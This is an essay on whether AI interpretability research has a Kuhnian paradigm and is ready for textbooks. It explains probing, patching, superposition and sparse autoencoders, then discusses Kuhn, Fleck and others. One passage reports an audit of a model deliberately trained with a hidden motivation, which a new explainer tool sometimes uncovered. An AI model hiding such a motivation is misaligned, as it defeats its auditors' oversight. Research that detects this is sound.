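# Is AI interpretability ready for consolidation, or still a field without a paradigm?

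## What interpretability research studies

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the rules the trained network follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases engineers do not understand those rules either.

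Consolidating interpretability means setting down its results, methods and standards for judging explanations in textbooks, courses, tools, benchmarks or rules. One test of whether the field is ready is whether someone could now write a textbook that would still be sound in ten years. The book would need results that later research does not overturn, methods that students can safely learn as standard, and an agreed way of telling good explanations from bad ones. Those who think it is too early to consolidate often say that the field has no paradigm yet. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared results, concepts, methods and standards that guide research in a settled science.

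### Looking inside a network

A language model given the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" will continue with "8". The model first splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on them and passes the result to the next.

Much of that arithmetic happens in neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which is set during training, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule called ReLU changes a negative sum to zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 1 computes 2×3 − 1×1 and outputs 5. If it receives 1 and 4 instead, the sum is −2 and it outputs 0. This output is the neuron's activation, though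 researchers also use the word for any number a network computes internally while processing an input. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's.

The answer "8" doesn't show how the model reached it. Training might have tied the words "webs" and "legs" directly to the number, or the model might first identify the animal as a spider and then look up how many legs spiders have. Explaining the behaviour from the inside means finding out which happens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment on this sentence with the company's model Claude. The researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens, which finds, for every word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern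 of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered "6".

Swapping the pattern gives stronger evidence than observing it, because a pattern can appear in the activations as a by-product, and then editing it would change nothing. Here the answer changed to match the edit, so later layers must have used the "spider" pattern as input.

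One problem is that models can reach right answers for the wrong reasons. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Mechanistic interpretability studies the general mechanisms by which a network solves a class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues describe it alongside two older threads of research: building models that people can read from the start, such as decision trees, and explaining why a model made a particular decision. The older threads already have a textbook, an online book on interpretability. Its chapter *Methods Overview* describes the book's focus as methods that researchers apply after training and that work on any kind of model. The doubt about a lasting textbook therefore applies mainly to mechanistic interpretability.

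### Tools for testing a guess

*Feature attribution* scores each part of an input by its influence on the output, often by measuring how much the output changes when that part changes slightly. On the spider sentence, it might give "webs" a high score, but it would not reveal the intermediate step.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher could collect activations from many sentences about spiders and many about other animals, then train a classifier to tell them apart. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. The information may be "leftover" from earlier processing, in the words of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

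*Ablation* and *patching* test for use. Ablation removes a part's activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces it with the activation that the same part had on another input. One could run the model on a sentence about ants, save the activations at some layer and paste them into the run on the spider sentence. The effect of the patch is a plain difference:

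effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers "8" to "6". A large effect means that the part matters for this answer. A small one is harder to read, because networks often have a second pathway that does the same job.

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change what the model does. They usually compute it by taking the average activation over examples that show some behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that do not. If v is the steering vector and h an activation, the steered activation is h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers have made models refuse more or fewer requests this way. They can do so without knowing how refusal works, and adding v may disturb several things at once.

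Probes, patching and steering vectors all start from a property or a part of the network that researchers have already chosen. To discover what a network represents without a prior guess, they need to divide it into meaningful pieces, and neurons are a poor choice of piece.

### Three features in two dimensions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature here is a property that the network represents internally, and researchers often take it to be a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) weighed three definitions of "feature" in *Toy Models of Superposition* and warned against committing to one too early.

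Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with colours. Suppose a network has two neurons and must store three features: red, green and blue. It can give each colour a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores a mixture by adding together the directions of the colours present. It reads the mixture back by measuring how far the stored point lies along each colour's direction and using ReLU to set negative readings to zero.

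| Colours present | Stored point | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one colour is present, the readings recover it exactly. With two, they still identify the right pair, but at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel, and white becomes indistinguishable from black. The scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. The first neuron takes the value 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue, while the second is positive for green and negative for blue. Neither neuron represents a single colour, so someone who studied them one at a time would see only a confusing mix of colours.

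Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. They trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

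Larger networks have room for far more features. A space of d dimensions holds only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved limits for a simplified model where each feature is either on or off. With d neurons and n features whose directions are suitably spread, a ReLU readout very probably identifies exactly which features are on as long as the average number on stays below the order of d/log n. If the readout has to work for every possible combination of features, the limit drops to the order of √d.

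Superposition is mathematically possible, and toy networks can learn it in training. It is less certain whether it explains polysemantic neurons in large language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 finding by Victor Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

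Two more tools are based on this idea. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. If it is trained on enough stored points from the colour example, it should recover the three directions. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. The standard example is continuing repeated text: after the sequence A B C A B, a language model tends to predict C. In small transformers, one attention head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A second head, the induction head, then attends to the token that followed the earlier B, which is C, and copies it. Researchers often find circuits by patching connections one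 at a time and keeping those where patching changes the output.

### A short chronology

Barez and colleagues trace the idea of distributed representations, in which a network spreads a concept over many units, to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn them. Modern work began with image models. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the filters of an image classifier called AlexNet had learned, and found that filters in the early layers responded to edges and those in deeper layers to more complex patterns. Others soon found neurons in language models that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

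Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, mostly among language-processing researchers, who catalogued the grammatical information in activations. A separate group published in the online journal *Distill*, where Chris Olah and colleagues launched the Circuits programme in 2020. They argued that networks consist of understandable features connected by understandable algorithms. Researchers went on to study induction heads in language models in 2022 and a small network that performs modular (clock-style) addition in 2023. By mid-2024 they were using sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from models with billions of weights. The method has roots in neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to natural images in 1996.

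Researchers have kept using older methods as new ones arrived. Sparse autoencoders are still being developed, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new variant. The Jacobian lens appeared in July 2026. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a trained explainer, a model that describes another model's activations in plain language. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation matches the original.

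Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company has already used the method, which is a few months old, in pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also tested it on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors with the explainer uncovered the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. But the explanations sometimes contain invented details, such as phrases that never occurred in the text. Rebuilding an activation accurately from its description shows that the description carries information about the activation. It does not prove that every sentence in the description is true.

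### What there is to settle

The textbook question is really three questions, and they could have different answers.

Exemplars are the solved problems that students learn from and researchers copy. The induction circuit is an obvious candidate. Consolidating it would mean presenting it as an established result, setting exercises on it and expecting new work to resemble it. That is safe only if the result lasts, which careful work does not guarantee. For example, in 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of tasks from abstract algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another. According to Barez and colleagues, a third team showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that included them.

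Methods can be taught while the results they produce are still in dispute. Patching, for example, is a well-defined operation even if a circuit found with it turns out to be wrong. A Stanford course already covers probing, steering, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction (matching a network's computations to a simpler causal diagram), and *The Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks* is a class handbook on current methods. For methods, consolidation would mean standard software, default choices and shared rules about what researchers can conclude from a given result. The rules are the hard part, because two people can run the same probe, get the same accuracy and disagree about whether it has explained anything.

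That leaves the criteria of success. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. In practice, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they rebuild activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they reproduce, and steering vectors by how far the behaviour shifts, although people use all three to steer models. The survey proposes a common scheme as a starting point, with five dimensions that include faithfulness (roughly, whether an explanation matches what the network actually computes). Consolidating the criteria would mean benchmarks with agreed passing scores, and perhaps rules that require developers to meet them. It would also affect the exemplars, because judging a problem solved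 requires a standard for solutions.

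## How textbooks settle a science

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that researchers in mature sciences usually agree that someone, such as Newton, has solved a group of problems before they agree on standards for judging solutions. They learn what a good solution looks like by copying that one, and may never agree on what makes it good. If Kuhn is right, interpretability could settle without an agreed definition of a good explanation, as long as its researchers had found some solutions worth copying.

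### From rival schools to replacement

Kuhn's account starts with competing schools. Before Newton, some writers on optics thought light was particles coming off objects. Others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and still others thought the eye sent something out. Each school built its case on the observations that suited it. Because the schools shared no starting point, each writer had to begin from the foundations and spent much of the book arguing with other schools.

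Then someone solves a problem so impressively that researchers leave the other schools. In the 1740s, investigators who thought of electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it and produced the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked did more than any other argument to win people over to his theory. By about 1780 electricians had stopped disputing first principles, although they had found few new kinds of electrical phenomena since 1740. Franklin's theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians also still disagreed about whether there was one electrical fluid or two, but they decided that no experiment could settle the matter and carried on with their work.

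A first exemplar can be incomplete and have known counterexamples. It has to beat its rivals on a few problems that researchers consider urgent and leave plenty of others to solve. Kuhn called the work that follows "normal science". Researchers measure important quantities more precisely, look for new places to compare theory with observation, and extend the theory to new cases. He compared this work to solving puzzles because researchers assume that a solution exists, and when someone fails to find it, colleagues blame the researcher rather than the theory.

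Some failures persist as anomalies. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. Astronomers were equally patient with a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which disappeared only when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. They had no sure way of knowing beforehand which anomaly would require a new theory.

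In a crisis, researchers lose confidence that ordinary work will remove the anomaly, and versions of the theory multiply. Phlogiston theory held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. By the early 1770s, it had almost as many versions as there were chemists studying gases. Sometimes ordinary work ends the crisis, and sometimes researchers leave the problem to a later generation. Otherwise, a new paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn held that scientists do not give up a paradigm until they have another, and that they usually lose something in the change. Phlogiston chemists could explain why metals are so alike, but Lavoisier's followers lost that explanation and for a long time stopped asking the question.

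### Two meanings of "paradigm"

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. Masterman (1970), in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, counted at least 21 senses of it in Kuhn's book and sorted them into three groups: a general view of the world, a community's shared habits and achievements, and a concrete object that people work with, such as a textbook, an instrument or an analogy. She supported Kuhn and credited him with the original idea that habits and concrete achievements can guide research before there is a theory. On her reading, interpretability could have a paradigm without a general theory of neural networks.

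In a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn distinguished two senses of "paradigm". The broad sense covers everything that explains why members of a research community understand each other and mostly agree in their judgements. He renamed this the "disciplinary matrix" and listed four main components: formulas, models, values and exemplars. The narrow sense covers only the exemplars, which he now considered the most novel and least understood part of the book.

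In the postscript, Kuhn also revised his account of immature fields, saying that their rival schools have paradigms too. A field matures when its researchers acquire a particular kind of paradigm, one that identifies difficult puzzles, gives clues to solving them and ensures that a clever researcher will succeed. So "pre-paradigmatic", taken literally, describes a condition that Kuhn no longer thought existed. A more useful question is whether a field's exemplars generate puzzles that people can solve.

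Researchers also don't need to agree on all the foundations of their field. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists all used the rules of combining proportions from John Dalton's atomic theory while arguing fiercely over whether atoms existed. Scientists can also share a value, such as consistency, and apply it differently. Einstein found the inconsistencies of early quantum theory intolerable, whereas Niels Bohr expected normal research to remove them.

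### Learning by doing the exercises

Newton's second law, f = ma, shows why exemplars matter so much in this account. A student who has memorised it still has to learn which form it takes in each situation. For a falling body it becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²

and for a pendulum of length l at angle θ it becomes

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

Students often report that they understood a chapter but could not do the problems at the end. The difficulty usually goes away when they see that a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn argued that researchers work the same way. Christiaan Huygens analysed a swinging solid body by treating it as a collection of Galileo's idealised pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli then found the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. Someone who had only read the general principle behind these solutions could have done little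 with it.

Textbooks supply the exercises, and in the natural sciences they largely replace the original literature until students start research. Kuhn noted that students accept the theories on the authority of the teacher and the book because they cannot weigh the evidence themselves. The worked applications teach students a way of working, though they look like evidence for the theories.

The history in textbooks is short and often wrong. Chemistry books credited Robert Boyle with defining the chemical element, but Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional definition to argue that elements do not exist. Newton credited Galileo with a discovery about the force of gravity, although Galileo's discussion of falling bodies rarely mentions forces. Authors select the parts of earlier work that answer today's questions, so earlier scientists seem to have been working on those questions too. This selection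 leaves out the disputes and makes the current methods look like the only possible ones.

Kuhn thought this narrow education was useful. In his 1963 paper *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research*, he argued that firm commitment lets scientists pursue detailed problems for years and makes them quick to notice when something is wrong, because they know exactly what to expect. Nye, in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views*, adds that Kuhn saw training in conformity to the textbook as part of why revolutions are rare.

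Karl Popper found this alarming, and replied in 1970 that Kuhn's normal scientist was a badly taught victim of indoctrination. In *Normal Science*, Schindler defends Kuhn by separating students from researchers. Students may take things on authority, but researchers have good reason to stay with a paradigm that has worked, as long as nobody has a better one. In *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, Rowbottom looks for a compromise in which some scientists in a group can defend the dominant theory while others attack it. Schindler's defence seems right, but it depends on the paradigm having actually worked. If students learned a method as standard before anyone had shown that it worked, their field could be as disciplined as normal science without having good reason to stay with the method.

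### From journal to handbook to textbook

Kuhn acknowledged in his preface that an almost unknown 1935 book by Ludwik Fleck, a Polish-Jewish microbiologist, had anticipated many of his own ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, Fleck held that people who exchange ideas form a "thought collective" with its own style of thinking, and that this collective eventually divides into an inner circle of professionals and an outer circle of laypeople.

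Fleck's book, *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*, follows a finding through several kinds of publication. In journals, authors write cautiously and under their own names, presenting results as preliminary and tied to particular materials and conditions. Their papers often contradict each other, so the editors of a specialist handbook have to choose among them and arrange what they keep according to a plan. The editors also drop the authors' names and most of the qualifications. Fleck thought that the plan then shapes the field, because it determines which concepts count as basic, which methods are respectable and whose work people forget. Textbook authors simplify the handbook's account for beginners, who learn it as common knowledge.

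In an invented example, a journal paper reports that one attention head appears to copy repeated text in the small models tested. A handbook then states that induction heads copy repeated text, and a textbook includes an exercise on finding the induction head. The claim becomes broader and more certain at each step, without any new experiment. This is harmless if later work has resolved the original doubts, but a reader of the textbook can't tell whether they were resolved or just left out.

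Fleck's main case was the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis introduced in 1906. The researchers who developed it began with wrong assumptions and results that others could not reproduce. Many laboratory workers adjusted the quantities and how they read the result until the test became dependable. Afterwards, the researchers remembered reaching their goal fairly directly.

### The periodic table as a teaching problem

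For Kuhn and Fleck the textbook comes at the end. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic system shows that writing one can also produce a discovery. The historian Michael Gordin tells the story in *A Well-Ordered Thing* (2004). In the late 1860s Mendeleev was writing *Principles of Chemistry* for students in St Petersburg. He had covered only eight of the 63 known elements by the end of the first volume and needed a compact way to organise the other 55. The first volume had ended with the halogens, such as chlorine, and the second was to begin with the alkali metals, such as potassium. Chemically, the two families are very different. Their atomic weights, in the values Mendeleev used in 1869, run side by side:

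| Halogen | Atomic weight | Alkali metal | Atomic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorine | 19 | Sodium | 23 |
| Chlorine | 35.5 | Potassium | 39 |
| Bromine | 80 | Rubidium | 85.4 |
| Iodine | 127 | Caesium | 133 |

Each alkali metal is slightly heavier than the halogen beside it. When Mendeleev extended the comparison to other families, he found that similar properties recur as atomic weight increases. He published a table in 1869, and by 1871 he was predicting the properties of elements that would fill its gaps. Chemists found three of them: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. The historian Stephen Brush examined chemistry textbooks of the period and found that few mentioned the periodic law before the discovery of gallium.

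Mendeleev, however, started with a common set of atomic weights that many chemists had adopted after a congress in Karlsruhe in 1860. Without such figures, the pattern in the table above would have been hard to see. Lothar Meyer, who had access to the same improved weights, published his own partial table in a book on chemical theory in 1864.

The table also outlasted its original basis, atomic weight. Tellurium is heavier than iodine, but its properties placed it before iodine. Mendeleev put it there, with a question mark beside its weight, and wrongly assumed that the measurement was mistaken. In 1913 Henry Moseley's X-ray measurements showed that the elements follow atomic number, now understood as the number of protons in the nucleus, which puts tellurium first. Students still learn a table descended from Mendeleev's, with a different explanation. A textbook can also last if its arrangement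 of the facts is sound, even when its theory is not.

### Feynman diagrams

David Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) is a study of what happens to a method as people teach it to each other. Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams in 1948 for calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. A calculation of how two electrons scatter is a long sum:

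c₁α + c₂α² + c₃α³ + …

where α is about 1/137. Each diagram shows one way the interaction can happen and stands for one contribution to a coefficient c. Because α is small, physicists can draw the few simplest diagrams, calculate those and ignore most of the rest.

Feynman's first presentation of his diagrams baffled most of his audience. Freeman Dyson then derived the diagrams from the accepted theory and wrote out rules for using them. Young theorists who were with Dyson at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton learned the technique there and later taught it to their own students at other universities. Kaiser found that physicists mostly learned the diagrams from someone who already used them. Written instructions alone were seldom enough. In the Soviet Union, where physicists had little contact with Americans, the diagrams came into use years later.

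This fits Kuhn's picture of learning by example, but the training did not produce uniformity. Feynman and Dyson already disagreed about whether the diagrams were pictures of physical processes or bookkeeping aids. Physicists who studied the forces inside atomic nuclei had to replace α with a number greater than one, so complicated diagrams could matter more than simple ones. They no longer had the original reason for drawing only a few diagrams, but they kept using diagrams anyway, with local conventions that students learned from their advisers. By the early 1960s Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley was using them in a programme meant to do without the theory from which Dyson had derived them.

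Kuhn allowed for some of this when he wrote that quantum mechanics is a paradigm for many groups but not the same paradigm for all of them. Kaiser's evidence goes further, because the tool stayed in use while the theory and standards around it varied. A technique that appears in every course may therefore hide disagreement about what its results mean.

### Rival programmes and mixed toolkits

Imre Lakatos disputed Kuhn's claim that one paradigm normally dominates. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he described science as a competition between programmes. Each has core assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up and others that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme progresses if the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and it degenerates if its supporters only explain facts after others have found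 them. Mendeleev's gaps for undiscovered elements counted strongly in his favour on this test. Lakatos also thought that a monopoly by one programme was bad for science.

Lakatos's test works better for judging past research programmes than for deciding whether to leave a current one. Paul Feyerabend objected that a degenerating programme may recover, so a rule without a time limit can never establish that it is time to leave. Lakatos accepted that staying could be rational if supporters admitted how badly the programme was doing. Interpretability researchers can still apply that condition by keeping a public record of what their approach predicted before each experiment and what it explained afterwards.

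In *Science and Values* (1984), Larry Laudan argued that the theories, methods and aims in a paradigm usually change at different times rather than all at once, and that scientists use whichever of them they still agree on to argue about the others. On this view, there may be no single moment when a field becomes ready for textbooks. Laudan's earlier book, *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), distinguished accepting a research tradition from pursuing it. It can be reasonable to work on an approach because it is solving problems quickly, even before there is enough evidence to believe it, so activity in a research area does not show that its results are ready to teach as fact.

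Hasok Chang goes furthest and questions whether a field should aim for one system at all. He argued in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early and would have learned more by keeping it alongside Lavoisier's chemistry. One of his reasons is the lost question about metals. Chang also points to satellite navigation, where engineers combine Newtonian mechanics, quantum physics and relativity without waiting for a theory that unites them.

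Kuhn thought that scientists reach great depth only because they concentrate on a narrow range of problems, which suggests an objection to Chang's call for several systems. A small field that divides its people among many systems may do none of them well. Chang doesn't ask for every possible system, so the disagreement is partly about how many a field can support. How a textbook presents them also matters. An author can teach two incompatible methods side by side and state where each has worked, although that is not the kind of science textbook Kuhn described.

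### Does the scheme fit engineering?

Kuhn based his account on physics, chemistry and astronomy. He wrote that scientists can choose problems their tools seem able to solve, while engineers often have to take problems that urgently need an answer. He also set technology, medicine and law apart as fields that exist mainly to meet an outside need. New journals and societies are therefore weaker evidence that such a field has a paradigm. Masterman disagreed about the daily work, arguing that basic, applied and technological research are all normally a matter of habit and puzzle-solving.

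Engineers learn from standard designs and worked problems much as physicists do, but they also keep a method because it works. Kuhn noted that people still use Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy as an engineering approximation for the stars. Engineers may also drop a method before it fails, because theory implies that it will. The historian Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), called such a predicted failure a presumptive anomaly. In the 1930s propeller aircraft were still improving, but aerodynamic theory implied that propellers would lose efficiency near the speed of sound, so a few engineers began work on jet engines.

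Interpretability researchers want both to understand how networks work and to catch faults in them. Kuhn's signs of maturity apply to the first aim. For the second, a field could be settled in a practical sense with little shared theory, if its methods reliably beat the alternatives on important tasks. The jet engine case suggests a further condition, that a method's record on today's models counts for less if there is already good reason to think it will fail on the next ones. This condition is relevant to interpretability because the models it studies change every few months.

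### Signs of a settled field

Kuhn thought that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum used to accompany a field's first paradigm, but had since acquired a prestige of their own. Conferences and courses are therefore weak evidence that a field has a paradigm. Widespread agreement is better evidence, but it could come from shared training or fashion, so the list below also includes signs that neither could easily produce alone.

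- Researchers in rival groups name the same solved problems as the field's best, and the solutions survive when outsiders re-examine them.
- Papers can use the basic terms without defining them afresh, and different authors mean the same thing by them.
- Separate teams that apply the same method to the same case reach the same conclusion.
- Arguments are mostly about particular results and seldom about what counts as an explanation.
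- The accepted solutions suggest further puzzles that competent newcomers can solve, and researchers sometimes predict a new fact before they find it.
- When a standard method fails, people first suspect a mistake in its use, and they can point to a record of successes that justifies doing so.
- On practical jobs, the standard methods do better than simpler or cheaper ones.
- New editions of textbooks add cases and correct details but keep most of the same worked problems.

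## Has interpretability had a paradigm at all?

Interpretability researchers have compared their field with Kuhn's account of science since at least 2020, and they disagree about where it fits. The usual view is that the field has not had a paradigm yet. Lee Sharkey, who is first author on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, thinks it has had one all along, borrowed from neuroscience, and that this paradigm is now in trouble. The usual view implies that a textbook written today would have little to consolidate, while Sharkey's implies that it would have plenty, though some of it might soon be out of date.

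### The case that there is no paradigm yet

The comparison with Kuhn goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits programme. It called Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability. Researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. The essay quotes an interview in which the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow doubted that interpretability even had "the right definitions".

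Without a shared standard, researchers used the standards of the field they had trained in. Those from deep learning wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, and those from human–computer interaction wanted to test explanations on users. Olah and colleagues preferred to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it. Circuits suited this approach because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. "Zoom In" made three such claims: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It compared them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

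Four years later, Olah still held this view. He and Jermyn wrote in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that interpretability had no established paradigm and that it was still debatable whether "features" were a sensible way to think about a model. In a mature science, they explained, a single measurement can test one theory of gravity against another, but researchers without a paradigm do not know which hypotheses to compare. A nineteenth-century physicist listing possible sources of the Sun's energy, for example, would have left out nuclear reactions.

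Kuhn thought that early researchers gather facts almost at random, because without a paradigm every fact seems about equally relevant. Some interpretability research fits that description. Someone picks a behaviour and a small model, looks for a circuit and reports it, and the next team picks a different behaviour. People who lack the right concept can also misread good data. The researcher Lucius Bushnaq illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a network tracks the entropy of a physical system, but the people studying the network have never heard of entropy. They find a feature that becomes more active when the system is warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. They would probably record it as polysemantic, meaning that it represents several unrelated things, although it represents only entropy.

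Many researchers in the field share some ideas, so anyone who says it has no paradigm has to explain why these ideas fall short of one. The most secure is a mathematical framework that Anthropic published in 2021. It rewrites a transformer's computation as a sum of simpler paths, and it splits each attention head into one part that determines which tokens the head attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. The framework follows from the design of transformers, with some technical gaps, and researchers have built a great deal on it. But it yields large matrices, and researchers still have to work out what they mean.

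Two other ideas address meaning more directly but have weaker support. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. Researchers tend to invoke it after they have found a direction. If a search fails, the hypothesis gives little help in telling whether the cause is poor data, an unsuitable model or a property that the network does not store as a direction. The second idea, superposition, would explain polysemantic neurons, but so would some rival accounts.

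### What "mechanistic" means

Researchers have not settled the name of the field either. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning the steps by which some internal states bring about others;
- any research on a network's internals, whether or not it tests causes;
- the work of one community, which grew out of Olah's programme and the movement concerned with AI safety;
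- all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A study that only trains a probe on a model's activations is mechanistic if the word covers all work on internals, but not if it requires a causal test. If the word refers to a community, it depends on who did the study. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe, suspected that the distinction mainly reflected a paper's authors' social network.

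When Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, most interpretability research was about image classifiers, and the dominant method was the saliency map, which applies feature attribution to pixels. He wanted a name that distinguished circuits from saliency maps. Language researchers who worked on probing had started their own workshop in 2018. In 2021 the Circuits researchers turned to language models too. They attracted newcomers from outside language research, many of whom feared that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 these newcomers mostly shared their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many of the established researchers never saw them.

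Established researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. Even people who knew the field well found it hard to say which work was mechanistic. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, classed activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited for the technique. Two other teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

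This is weaker evidence for a missing paradigm than its resemblance to Kuhn's rival schools implies. The early schools of optics disagreed about what light was, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities with much the same goals and methods, which even repeated the same arguments about correlation and causation. They blame the split on culture and historical accident. The two groups barely read each other, yet both ended up probing, analysing neurons and testing causes, so they probably have more in common than their vocabulary suggests.

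Another response is to fix the term by definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- It is *model-level*: it explains the network that assigns probabilities to the next token, and leaves aside the software around it. Explaining a chatbot by reading its written reasoning does not qualify.
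- It is *ontic*: it refers to things that are really present in the network. A useful rule of thumb does not qualify.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it traces how the input leads to the output, step by step and without gaps. A correlation does not qualify, and neither does a statement of what some part is for.
- It is *falsifiable*.

This definition is clear but strict. Saphra and Wiegreffe discussed earlier proposals that explanations should run from input to output, and pointed out that induction heads explain only part of this process. A full explanation would also have to cover how the model detects that the text repeats, and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting it. The definition would therefore count induction heads, the field's standard example, as an incomplete explanation.

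Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the field depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new data. Kuhn's normal scientists make a similar assumption about their puzzles, but interpretability researchers have fewer solved puzzles to justify it, which gives some support to the view that they have no paradigm yet.

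### A paradigm borrowed from neuroscience

Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a forum post based on a talk at Google DeepMind, denied that mechanistic interpretability had ever lacked a paradigm. In his view, it took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from two older fields. One is computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information. The other is connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units. People in those fields already held that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, that representations can be added on top of one another, and that abstract ones are built from simpler ones. Sharkey found parallels in methods, standards and findings as well:

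| In neuroscience | In interpretability |
|---|---|
| David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what single neurons specialise in (1959) | Researchers label a neuron by the inputs that activate it most |
| Experimenters burn, cool or stimulate brain tissue | Researchers ablate or patch activations |
| Sparse coding describes data with a few active elements (1996) | Sparse autoencoders |
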